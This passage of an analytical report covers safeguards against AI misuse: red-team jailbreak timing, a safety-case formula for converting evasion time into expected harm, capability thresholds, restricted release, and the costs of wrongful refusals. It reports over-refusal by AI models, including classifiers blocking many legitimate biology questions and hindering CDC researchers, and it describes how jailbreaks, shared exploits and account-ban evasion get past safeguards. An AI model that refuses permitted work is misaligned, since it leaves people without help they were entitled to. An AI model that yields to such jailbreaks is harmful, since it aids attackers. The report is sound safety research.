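The last two rows differ by 0.85 percentage points, or about one such epidemic every 120 years. The experts therefore thought protective measures could remove almost 90% of the risk added by AI. But these measures included keeping the models' weights private and making DNA companies check their customers and orders, as well as protecting against jailbreaks, so the survey doesn't show how much of the benefit would come from jailbreak robustness alone.

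Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists on that test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

Forecasters in a later survey made the opposite mistake about practical help. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of Hong and colleagues' trial. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI models would complete the three central tasks, but only 5.2% did. The virologists' median forecast was 40%, further off than the superforecasters'.

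After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate for a major outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, so the risk from deliberate misuse must be lower than these figures. It also counted outbreaks that caused at least $1 trillion in damage, even if they killed fewer people.

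The forecasters disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. In the first round, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference, though the range narrowed considerably in the second. But they agreed that better results for novices would be a bad sign. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people with models succeeded, against 5% without, their median estimate would rise to 0.7%. They expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed with 2026 models, but they had misjudged the 2025 models.

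## From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

Red teams can report how long they took to get past a model's safeguards, but a figure like 50 hours doesn't show whether the model is safe to release. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to turn such figures into an estimate of expected harm.

The method relies on the fact that finding a jailbreak can take more time than the jailbreak saves. Suppose the bakery's chatbot would save the rival ten days of failed cakes. If he needs two days to jailbreak it, he still gains eight, but if he needs twelve, he would do better with cookbooks and may give up before he finishes. A developer therefore needs to know how long evasion takes, how much time the model saves, and how long attackers are willing to keep going.

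The method covers novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the person works on it for more than two weeks.

### Measuring the cost of evasion

The developer first asks threat-modelling experts to write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need at each stage of a project. The people who build the safeguards don't see these requests, so they can't tune the safeguards to them.

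A red team then tries to get the requests answered. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the helpful-only model's answer). Each tester's results form a curve that shows the number of requests answered after a given number of hours.

Clymer and colleagues make the test easier than a real attack in several ways, so that it overstates the risk. Testers can start with the easiest requests, while a real attacker has to ask whatever the project requires next. Testers also learn the score of every answer they submit. They can search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets, as a novice could. The developer pays a bonus for success, drops contractors who do much worse than their peers, and avoids hiring anyone who owns shares in the company.

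Account bans need a separate test. If the developer kept banning its own red team, the testers would spend their time opening accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks. So instead of banning testers, the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their score. Another team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods the team can't try, such as using a stolen identity.

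Replacing banned accounts can easily take longer than the jailbreaking itself. Suppose a tester works for 40 hours, or five eight-hour days, and would have been banned six times. If each new account takes three days to obtain, the bans would add 18 days to the five days of work.

The test also has to account for patching. A tester with a universal jailbreak could get every request answered in one afternoon, while a real attacker would spread the questions over months as the developer kept patching jailbreaks. In the paper's example, the developer patches every 24 hours in deployment. In the test, it also patches after every three answers, because experts judge that a novice can't use more than three a day.

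Assuming daily patching is optimistic, since Anthropic expected many repairs to take up to ten days. In that time, an attacker who asks three questions a day gets 30 answers from one jailbreak, which might be most of what they need.

### The formulas

The uplift model converts these curves into risk. For any situation, the expected harm per year is:

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the expected damage from each success. *t* is the time an attacker spends before stopping, *f*(*t*) describes how common each length of time is, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt of that length succeeds. The integral averages *p*(*t*) over all attackers, from those who quit after a few weeks to those who continue for years.

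Only *p*(*t*) differs between the situations the developer compares. Experts estimate one curve, *p*_none(*t*), for a world without the model, and another, *p*_pre(*t*), for attackers who have the helpful-only model. The curve for the safeguarded model, *p*_post(*t*), comes from delaying the helpful-only curve:

*p*_post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_pre(*r*/*Q*)

In this formula, *r* is the number of requests the attacker has had answered so far, and *Q* is the number they would make per day with the helpful-only model. Dividing *r* by *Q* gives the days they would have needed without safeguards. *E*(*r*), which comes from the red team, is the total time spent evading safeguards to get *r* answers. If an attacker would have had a 10% chance of success after 30 days without safeguards, and evasion takes them 20 days, they reach the same 10% chance after 50 days.

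The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded model minus the risk with no model:

*U* = *R*_post − *R*_none

*R*_none has to use the no-model curve, *p*_none. The paper's printed formula uses *p*_pre instead, which must be a mistake because it conflicts with the paper's definitions. Using *p*_pre would also make the baseline as dangerous as an unprotected model, so any safeguard would appear to make the world safer than having no model.

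### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose ten people a year start working on an attack. How long each is willing to work before giving up follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 50 days, so the share still working after *t* days is e^(−*t*/50). The work takes 200 days without AI and 60 days with the helpful-only model. Only people who finish the work can succeed, and each of them has a 20% chance.

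Without the model, about 1.8% of attackers last the necessary 200 days, which gives about 0.04 successes a year. With the helpful-only model, 30% last the necessary 60 days, which gives about 0.60. The helpful-only model therefore adds about 0.57 successes a year, or more than one every two years.

Suppose the developer wants to add no more than 0.05 successes a year, or one every 20 years. If a success would kill 10,000 people, that still means 500 expected deaths a year. With *E* as the days of evasion needed for the whole project, the requirement is:

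10 × 0.2 × (e^(−(60 + *E*)/50) − e^(−200/50)) = 0.05

The solution is about 97 days. Every 35 days of delay from evasion halves the number of attackers who last long enough to finish, so the first few weeks prevent more attacks than the last few.

The requirement also depends on the number of attempts.

| Attempts a year | Successes added by the helpful-only model | Evasion cost needed to add only 0.05 |
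|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 6 days |
| 3 | 0.17 | 54 days |
| 10 | 0.57 | 97 days |
| 20 | 1.1 | 114 days |
| 100 | 5.7 | 134 days |

If there is one attempt a year, safeguards need to delay an attacker by only a week. At three attempts a year, slightly more than Righetti's central estimate, the required delay is nearly two months. With more attempts, it approaches 140 days but never exceeds it. The model saves an attacker 140 days, so one who spends that long evading safeguards finishes no sooner than one who doesn't use the model.

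This ceiling is useful because nobody knows how many attackers there are. A developer wouldn't need to estimate that number if it could show that evading its safeguards takes more time than its model saves. But the ceiling depends on what else attackers can use. If a competitor's unprotected model already cut the work to 80 days, this model would save only 20 more. Safeguards that took 20 days to evade would then be enough, although the world would be no safer.

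The assumption about how long attackers persist has only a modest effect on the requirement. Righetti's estimates imply more very patient attackers than an exponential distribution does: the share still working roughly halves each time the duration doubles. If the ten attackers had each already worked for a month and then followed this pattern, the requirement would rise from 97 days to about 111.

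### Hours and days

Published red-team results are in hours of work, while the example uses calendar days, and the risk estimate depends heavily on how hours are converted to days. The table shows added successes per year for two kinds of attacker, assuming slow experiments make the project itself equally long for both.

| Time needed for evasion | Attacker works 8 hours a day | Attacker works 10 hours a week |
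|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 7 hours | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 50 hours | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| 120 hours | 0.41 | 0.08 |

The times come from real tests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who also co-wrote the safety case, says that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. The people who finished Anthropic's public challenge took an average of 50 hours, and 40 questions would take 120 hours at the pace of the challenge's last question.

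For someone working full time, 97 days is almost 780 hours, and none of these delays comes close to that. For someone with ten hours a week, 97 days is only about 140 hours, so the longest delay nearly meets the requirement. Safeguards that seem adequate against a hobbyist may therefore hardly slow down someone working full time.

The comparison probably underestimates safeguards, because these times come from skilled people and include no penalty for bans. A novice would usually take longer, unless they could copy someone else's jailbreak.

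### A sudden universal jailbreak

A test before release can't show what will happen when millions of people start using the model. Clymer and colleagues therefore simulated the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless.

In the simulation, novices begin their attempts on random dates. Until the jailbreak appears, they make slow progress against the safeguards. Afterwards, they progress as quickly as they would with the helpful-only model, and those partway through keep their earlier progress. Averaged over many runs, the risk rose soon after the jailbreak appeared, crossed the developer's limit after three months, and eventually levelled off.

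The delay exists because an attacker who gets answers from a jailbreak still has to build the weapon. Clymer and colleagues conclude that a "grace period" of one month would be short enough, though they describe the choice of one month as arbitrary. Within a month of predicting that risk will exceed the limit, the developer has to improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the model.

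If the month starts when the developer notices the problem, the developer has two months to notice it. That should be plenty of time to notice a jailbreak posted on a public forum, but it may not be enough for one that a small group keeps secret. According to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the company knew of no public universal jailbreak of its upgraded classifiers since May 2025, but fixing the ones that its bounty hunters and outside testers found had taken longer than it hoped.

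The three-month grace period depends on the invented example's settings, especially how far below the limit the risk was before the jailbreak, so it is not a general finding. A developer whose safeguards only just met the limit would have no grace period, because attackers who were nearly finished would speed up immediately. In the example, once the rate has settled, attackers with the helpful-only model add about 0.05 successes a month, which is the whole year's allowance.

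The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't attract new attackers. If news of it prompted 50 people to start at once, the risk would cross the limit sooner. If an attacker could cause mass harm within a few days of getting a jailbreak, a month would be far too long. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast attacks as an open problem.

### The argument as a whole

The safety case combines these estimates into an argument that the safeguarded model's added risk stays below a limit, *T*. The developer chooses *T* by putting numbers on the risk levels in its own policy. One option is to set *T* to the risk from a less capable model that the developer would be willing to release without safeguards.

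For the argument to work, helping novices along the chosen route must be the only way the model could add that much risk. The tests must not understate the risk, either now or a month ahead. The developer must also act within the grace period and keep the safeguards in place for as long as people can use the model.

Shah and colleagues distinguish safety cases that argue a model can't cause the harm from those that rely on red-teaming. Clymer's team assumes that the helpful-only model is dangerous, so they need red-teaming. But red-teaming supports only part of their argument. The paper lists only expert assessment as evidence for several other claims, including that the requests are representative and that the uplift model is cautious. That is acceptable in an example, but a real safety case built this way could have excellent red-team data and still be wrong because the experts overlooked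 a route to the weapon.

During the eleven-month gap in its contractors' classifiers that The Next Web reported, Anthropic would have failed the requirement to keep safeguards in place. A red team testing the public version would have found the safeguards hard to evade and had no way of discovering the gap.

### Which assumptions matter most

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them cautious. This is easier for some assumptions than for others.

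One assumption is that attempts are independent. This matters less than it seems for the expected number of successes, because expected values add up whether or not the events are connected. An average of 0.05 successful attacks a year could mean one every 20 years or five together once a century. The second pattern could do much more harm, since five simultaneous epidemics might overwhelm hospitals that could have handled one. The formula doesn't account for this because it assigns every success the same expected damage.

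Another assumption is that the model affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. This leaves out some benefits of safeguards. An attacker may stop because they fear that the developer will report them to the police, even if getting a new account would take only an afternoon. It also leaves out some of the danger, because a capable model may lead people to try who otherwise wouldn't.

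Suppose there would be 10 attempts a year without the model and 20 with it. Evading the safeguards would then have to take about 132 days, compared with 114 if all 20 people would have tried anyway. A delay equal to the time the model saves would no longer bring the uplift to zero, because the extra people would sometimes succeed even with no net time saved. Strong safeguards might discourage many of them from starting, though, so 132 days is probably too high.

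The formula also adds evasion time to working time, which assumes that an attacker can't do both at once. Someone who runs an automated search for jailbreaks overnight loses very little working time, so money may be the more relevant constraint. Even for the two strongest models, the minimum cost that Timm and colleagues calculated was $14,200, less than half of the $30,000 that a novice might have, although the true cost could be much higher.

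The most serious problem is that attackers can share jailbreaks. In the example, every attacker needs 97 days to evade the safeguards, but someone who copies a working jailbreak from a forum may need only minutes. If a tenth of attackers had such a jailbreak and the rest still needed 97 days, the added successes would double, from 0.05 to 0.10 a year. Even if the safeguards stopped everyone else, the developer would miss its target once more than about 9% of attackers had a shared jailbreak.

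Average evasion time is therefore a poor summary. If half of attackers could evade a safeguard immediately and the other half needed 194 days, the average would be the same 97 days, but the safeguard would allow more than five times as many added successes as the target. A developer using this method should look at the fastest route available to many people rather than the typical red-teamer's time.

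Clymer's team partly accounts for the sharing of jailbreaks. The red team keeps working after the release and can use anything it finds online, so a public jailbreak would quickly lower the measured effort. The hypothetical developer also buys jailbreaks on the black market when their price falls to what a novice might pay. Anthropic's bounty for a universal jailbreak had risen to as much as $45,000 by February 2026, which is more than a novice with $30,000 could offer. But a seller could earn more by selling to several buyers, and none of these measures reveals a jailbreak that circulates only among people the developer can't observe.

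### How developers and researchers have used such estimates

AISI, which helped develop the method, presents it as one possible way to link safeguard tests to decisions, and expects developers to adapt it. Anthropic's risk report contains many of the same inputs, including its forecast of how often jailbreaks will be available and results from a bounty programme with over 100 active hackers a month. But Anthropic doesn't combine these into a number. It concludes that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon is "very low but not negligible".

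A verbal rating avoids false precision, and Clymer's team describes its own uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain inputs. But readers can't tell how a verbal rating would change if there were twice as many attackers or if repairs took three times as long. In the invented example, a reader who doubts that there are ten attempts a year can substitute another number and see how much the estimate changes.

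Some later work on measuring risk does not account for safeguards. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) assumes that attackers can use all of a model's relevant abilities, but notes that modelling their access explicitly will become more important as safeguards improve.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) accounts for safeguards more simply, through an exposure factor. It multiplies the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success, subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI, and then multiplies the result by the exposure factor. The factor is 1 for ordinary public access, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher than 1 for models anyone can download. In the invented example, the 97 days needed for evasion reduce the added harm to about 9% of what it would be without safeguards,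 so the equivalent factor would be 0.09.

For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues calculate that exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that ordinary public access would add around $67 billion in harm a year. They chose most of the inputs themselves, and the result depends heavily on an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year. If the true cost were $100 billion, the low end of the range they cite, exposure of about 7.5% would be low enough. They warn that the 1.5% figure is a target for auditors to test, not evidence that any existing safeguards meet it.

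Their method is easier to apply to several companies at once, but it doesn't include a way to measure the exposure factor. Clymer's method could supply part of that measurement, since an auditor can check red-team times and ban penalties.

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues judged the evidence too thin to support any number. More red-teaming alone wouldn't provide enough evidence, because it measures only how long evasion takes. A developer also has to know how much time the model saves, and the example's figure of 140 days was invented. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety testing relies too much on benchmarks and red-teaming, and that developers should routinely measure how much more harm people could do with a model than with conventional tools.

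## How the bar rises as models become more capable

As models improve, they usually save an attacker more time. A safeguard that was strong enough for last year's model may therefore be too weak for this year's, even if it is just as hard to evade.

More capable models need stronger jailbreak defenses partly because each successful jailbreak gives the attacker more. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (December 2026) reports results from AISI's hardest test of attacks on a simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that weren't interrupted. GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months before GPT-6 Astra, never completed a run. An attacker with a perfect jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol would probably still have failed at this task, while one who jailbroke either Astra model could have completed it.

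The test was easier than a real attack. Because of a set-up error, both Astra models started further inside the network than AISI intended. A real attacker would also have to break in and avoid the security staff.

A more capable model can also provide the same help in fewer or vaguer answers, so a jailbreak that was once too limited to matter may become enough for catastrophic misuse.

### Rerunning the example

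In the risk model's invented example, ten people a year attempt an attack that takes 200 days without AI. The helpful-only model cuts that to 60 days. To keep the model from adding more than 0.05 successes a year, safeguards must take about 97 days to evade.

Suppose a newer model cuts the work to 20 days. A third model is just as fast but gives better advice, which raises the success rate among people who finish the work from 20% to 40%.

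| Work with the helpful-only model | Chance of success after finishing | Successes added a year without safeguards | Successes added if evasion takes 97 days | Evasion needed to add only 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 20% | 0.57 | 0.05 | 97 days |
| 20 days | 20% | 1.3 | 0.16 | 137 days |
| 20 days | 40% | 2.6 | 0.35 | 172 days |

A developer that kept its old safeguards would exceed its limit about threefold with the second model and sevenfold with the third. To stay within the limit, safeguards must make attackers spend one more day on evasion for every extra day of work the model saves them. If the model also doubles attackers' chance of success, safeguards must add another 35 days, the delay needed to halve the number of attackers who last long enough to finish.

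The third model can also help an attacker even when jailbreaking it takes longer than the time it saves, which was not true in the original example. This model saves 180 days, but someone who spends 180 days evading its safeguards is still twice as likely to succeed as someone who works without it. With a very large number of attackers, the required delay approaches 215 days.

These figures are for the whole project, so the required time per answer rises even faster if the attacker needs fewer answers. With 40 answers, 97 days is about two and a half days each. If the third model can give the same help in ten answers, 172 days is about 17 days each, or seven times as much. People who finished Anthropic's public challenge took an average of about six hours per question, though account bans would have slowed them down. Fewer queries also give monitors fewer chances to catch the attacker.

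Vague answers from a protected model become more useful to an attacker as freely available models improve, because those models can fill in the routine details. They help less if only the protected model can supply the missing details.

A model that does better on tests won't necessarily save attackers this much time. If novices fail mainly because they handle their equipment badly, a more knowledgeable model might leave the 60 days almost unchanged. The laboratory trial with mid-2025 models found little benefit, and without a newer trial it is hard to say whether the requirement for biological weapons has risen by a week or by several months.

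### Thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards

Developers set capability thresholds, which describe what a model could do or help somebody do, and add safeguards when a model reaches one. They don't publish requirements like those above for how hard the safeguards must be to evade.

Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold triggered its ASL-3 protections. In 2026, the company replaced it with two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. OpenAI's framework uses the levels High and Critical in each field it tracks.

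| Threshold | Whose ability it concerns | What protection follows |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 (Anthropic, before 2026) | People with a basic technical background | ASL-3 protections against misuse and theft |
| CB-1 (Anthropic) | People with a basic technical background | Classifiers, vetted exemptions, bounties, rapid repairs and security against theft |
| CB-2 (Anthropic) | Well-resourced teams that lack a rare specialist | No fixed list; Anthropic has used broader blocking and vetted access |
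| High, biology and chemistry (OpenAI) | Novices making known weapons | Sufficient safeguards before release |
| High, cyber (OpenAI) | Attackers who could automate work that now limits them | Sufficient safeguards before release |
| Critical, biology and chemistry (OpenAI) | Experts making new weapons, or a model working without people | Safeguards during development as well |
| Critical, cyber (OpenAI) | A model working without people | Safeguards during development as well |

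The higher thresholds involve more capable attackers, who are harder to deter with a long delay than novices. According to The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026), Anthropic directed its 2025 safeguards mostly at novices because its models were then "well below the threshold" for helping sophisticated users with dangerous biology. Anthropic says it can no longer give that assurance.

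In Mythos 5's system card, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called the second judgment "much less clear" than for earlier models. The model was poor at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious mistakes, so Anthropic concluded that it couldn't replace most world-class specialists. But Anthropic thought the model could probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* reports that Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.1.

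The verdict depends heavily on the threshold's wording. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that Anthropic narrowed the definition of CB-2 to cover only models that can substitute for scarce human expertise. This is a serious objection, because a model can make a team much more dangerous without replacing anyone on it. Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5 suggests that the model would meet a threshold based on substantial help to well-resourced teams.

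gentic.news, a website about AI, argues that gaps in measurement bias developers towards deciding that a model hasn't crossed a threshold, and suggests adding intermediate warning levels. In practice, Anthropic has sometimes acted before it was sure. It applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 in 2025 without establishing that the model needed them, and added safeguards against CB-2 risks to Fable 5 despite its verdict. That caution reduces the harm from a mistaken verdict, but it depends on the company's choosing to be cautious again next time.

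OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber in September 2026. This level is for models that can independently find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*). In November, OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised security research. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was rated High (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*).

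Thresholds are useful only if developers can tell when a model has reached them, and this is becoming harder. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it is less confident in its assessment of this model than in its assessments of earlier models, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

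### Keeping the strongest abilities from the public

If a developer can't make a model hard enough to jailbreak, it can restrict who can use it. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi writes that public access would have given attackers unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, though he says he is taking Anthropic's word for this. Anthropic instead gave the model to selected organisations so they could fix their software first. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, these included government agencies, financial institutions and large software providers.

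Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said the company had held Mythos back for four months. The public got Mythos-class abilities only in June, through Fable 5, which lacked the most dangerous ones.

Anthropic at first blocked almost all biology requests to Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that skilled attackers can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Blocking whole subjects let Anthropic identify intent less accurately, but it sent many harmless questions to a weaker model. An update in August reduced these diversions by about 85%, though Fable 5 still wouldn't help with professional work in virology, toxicology or molecular design.

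Anthropic relaxed the blocks again in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with 60% fewer blocked in cyber and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. That is possible if the company mostly stopped blocking harmless requests, but we can't tell whether it did from the number of blocks alone.

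In September, OpenAI also planned a broad release of GPT-6 Astra but allowed only a limited group of testers to use the model's full cyber abilities, according to Fried (2026), *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*.

By November, Anthropic and OpenAI were both widening access to their strongest cyber models. Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.2 to more vetted organisations in the US and abroad. Help Net Security reports that Claude Enterprise customers outside Anthropic's cyber verification programme could also use the model through Claude Security, a tool that scans code for vulnerabilities. OpenAI had given GPT-6 Cyber to selected security customers and planned to offer it within weeks to everyone approved for its Daybreak Red programme. OpenAI also added checks that a user's requests match what they are authorised to do, and by default it accepts automated requests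 only from approved networks.

Restricted release gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers can find them with the same model. An attacker who wants full access then has to pass the vetting, steal an approved account or steal the model itself, so those barriers matter as much as the difficulty of jailbreaking. The risk of a leak grows with each organisation approved. If each one independently had a 1% chance of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39% with 50 organisations and over 99% with 500.

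State-backed groups are the hardest to keep out. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes Anthropic as finding research linked to states of concern whose members "routinely evade our access controls". Anthropic says in Mythos 5's system card that a determined, highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. Anthropic didn't think such states were prioritising this.

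At the end of November, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company first wanted to improve its alignment standards and the protection of its weights. Amodei called the delay precautionary and said no incident or specific concern had prompted it.

### When other tools catch up

The bar for a particular ability can also fall, because a jailbreak adds less once other tools offer the same help. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, the 2021 software flaw. A jailbreak in December 2021 would have been severe, but one that produced the same output today would not be, because every security scanner now detects the flaw.

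Anthropic applies similar reasoning to what Fable 5 blocks. It tries to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find, but wants to let it find the rest because defenders need to find and fix them. As competing models improve, Fable 5 would be allowed to find more vulnerabilities under the same policy.

Average scores can make the remaining uplift look smaller than it is. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities, only 8.3 percentage points more than Opus 5.5 without safeguards. But according to Anthropic, a security firm found that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos discovered had been missed by every other frontier model it tested. Those bugs are the uplift Mythos would give an attacker who already has the other models.

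Other companies can train models on the answers of a developer's model, which can make the developer's safeguards less valuable. In October, Amodei said he was worried that such copies could inherit dangerous abilities without the restrictions, according to *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026). Once such a copy is freely available, an attacker gains much less from jailbreaking the original because they can use the copy instead.

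The Log4Shell example makes the falling bar look more reassuring than it should. Finding that flaw is less dangerous today largely because defenders know about it and can fix it. If an ability becomes ordinary because several companies sell it, attackers still have it, and instructions for making a dangerous virus remain harmful however many models can write them.

The total risk can therefore grow without any company exceeding its own limit. Suppose ten models come out one after another, and each adds 0.05 successful attacks a year, or one every 20 years, to what was already possible. Together, the ten models add one attack every two years.

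The fixed baselines of 2021 and 2023 prevent this for the risks that OpenAI and Anthropic apply them to. But a fixed baseline doesn't show whether a safeguard on one model still prevents anything, since an attacker may be able to get the same help from another model. A developer needs the moving baseline to decide whether a particular safeguard is worth keeping, and a fixed one to judge how much more dangerous the world has become.

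Anthropic's policy partly addresses the second question. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi notes that Anthropic is supposed to be candid in its risk reports about the overall danger, even when its own models add little to it. He also argues that if Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations really are the minimum for safety, doing less would not be enough by Anthropic's own standard.

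One company can report the total but can't control it, because its competitors may keep releasing models. A government body that reviewed every frontier model could set a limit for all of them together. Bettelheim and Owens describe growing calls for US government safety standards to replace the voluntary consultations between developers and federal officials, with CAISI as a possible focus.

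## Biological, chemical, cyber and fraud misuse compared

A safeguard that stops 99% of attackers would cut fraud losses by roughly 99%, but it might not be enough against biological weapons, because one of the remaining attackers could start an epidemic. The table compares the four kinds of misuse, and most of its entries are rough judgements.

| Feature | Biological | Chemical | Cyber | Fraud |
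|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst harm from one success | An epidemic that kills millions | Usually tens or hundreds of deaths | Usually one victim's losses, but occasionally damage across many systems | One person's savings or one company's payment |
| Answers needed | Guesses range from one to thousands | Probably fewer than for biology | Dozens to hundreds of turns per attack | Often one, which the fraudster reuses |
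| Willing attackers | Perhaps a few serious attempts a year | Few | Thousands or tens of thousands | Probably even more, since fraud takes less skill |
| Time to respond | Months before release, but little once a disease spreads | Months before release, almost none after | Days or weeks for most attacks | Long, because losses build up gradually |
| Physical obstacles | Laboratory work, production and delivery | Materials, production and delivery | Almost none | Almost none, apart from collecting the money |
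| Cost of blocking legitimate users | High for medicine and public health | High for industry and research | Very high, because defenders do the same tasks | High, because a scam can look like an ordinary email |

### Biology

Biological attacks are very rare. Fortune (2026) cites a medical journal's finding that biological agents account for 0.02% of terrorist attacks in history. But a successful attack could do so much harm that even a very low rate would be a serious risk.

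Suppose three people a year try to start an epidemic. One in 20 of them has a jailbreak that lasts long enough to be useful, and one in 50 of those succeeds. That is 0.003 successes a year, or about one every 330 years. If each success killed a million people, the average would still be 3,000 deaths a year.

With these numbers, the chance of no epidemic in 50 years would be 86%. A developer therefore can't tell from the absence of an epidemic whether its biology safeguards are good enough, and has to rely on red teams and uplift trials.

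Those tests need to look for jailbreaks that keep working. Digital Trends, relaying a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Cisco researchers got potentially dangerous answers about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, gives success rates as high as 88%. This is good evidence that the safeguards can be bypassed, but weaker evidence that a novice could get a weapon this way, since five turns provide far less help than months of advice.

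The attacker also faces obstacles that no chatbot can remove. In Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*, the bioweapons expert Jens Kuhn says that a major problem for experienced people is "not necessarily making the virus but turning it into a weapon". But such obstacles can weaken, and the same jailbreak becomes more dangerous if companies get worse at screening DNA orders. Ynetnews also describes a study in which AI tools generated variant genetic sequences that some companies' screening missed, although the researchers proposed ways to improve the screening.

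### The cost of wrongful blocks

Because so few people want a biological weapon, nearly everyone a biology classifier blocks is innocent. Suppose a million people use a model for legitimate biology and three want a weapon. A classifier that catches all three and wrongly blocks one legitimate user in 1,000 would block about 333 innocent people for every attacker.

That tradeoff may be worthwhile. If each wrongful block wastes a day's work, the total loss is 1,000 days, or about four working years, which seems small compared with the benefit of reducing the risk of an epidemic. If the classifier wrongly blocks 10% of legitimate users, the loss is 400 working years, including time that some people would have spent developing vaccines. Specialists could face rates like that, since Anthropic's retrained classifier wrongly blocked 21.5% of a set of graduate-level biology questions.

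Wrongful blocks have reportedly affected public health work already. Digital Trends reports that Claude's restrictions interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) trying to work with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. The claim comes from the Journal's investigation, and Constantin repeats it, so the two reports aren't independent.

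The outbreak was probably the one that had killed three people by early May 2026 on a cruise ship that had sailed from Argentina. If so, Claude was probably not the CDC's main problem. The Los Angeles Times' *The CDC is not even a player* (2026) reports that the agency had lost scientists to layoffs and was largely absent from the early response. Experts told the paper that the outbreak hadn't grown out of control because hantavirus doesn't spread easily. The same refusals could do far more damage during an outbreak of a disease as contagious as measles.

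This mistake should be easy to prevent. The CDC is among the easiest organisations to vet, and a developer could approve it for a less restricted model before the next outbreak. Students and three-person companies are much harder to vet, so most of the remaining mistakes would probably affect them.

OpenAI executives, worried about the same problem, reportedly told staff that models shouldn't refuse too often because this would block health researchers (The Decoder and Digital Trends both relay this from the Journal). The concern is reasonable, but it also suits OpenAI's commercial interests, since the company loses customers when its model refuses. Unless a developer publishes how often its models wrongly block requests, outsiders can't tell whether it has struck a sensible balance.

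Even a careful investigation may not show whether a user was wrongly blocked. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*), but it didn't claim that they meant harm. A developer that blocked only users with proven intent to cause harm would miss most attackers, so developers have to accept blocking some people doing ordinary research.

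### How far the biological bar applies to chemistry

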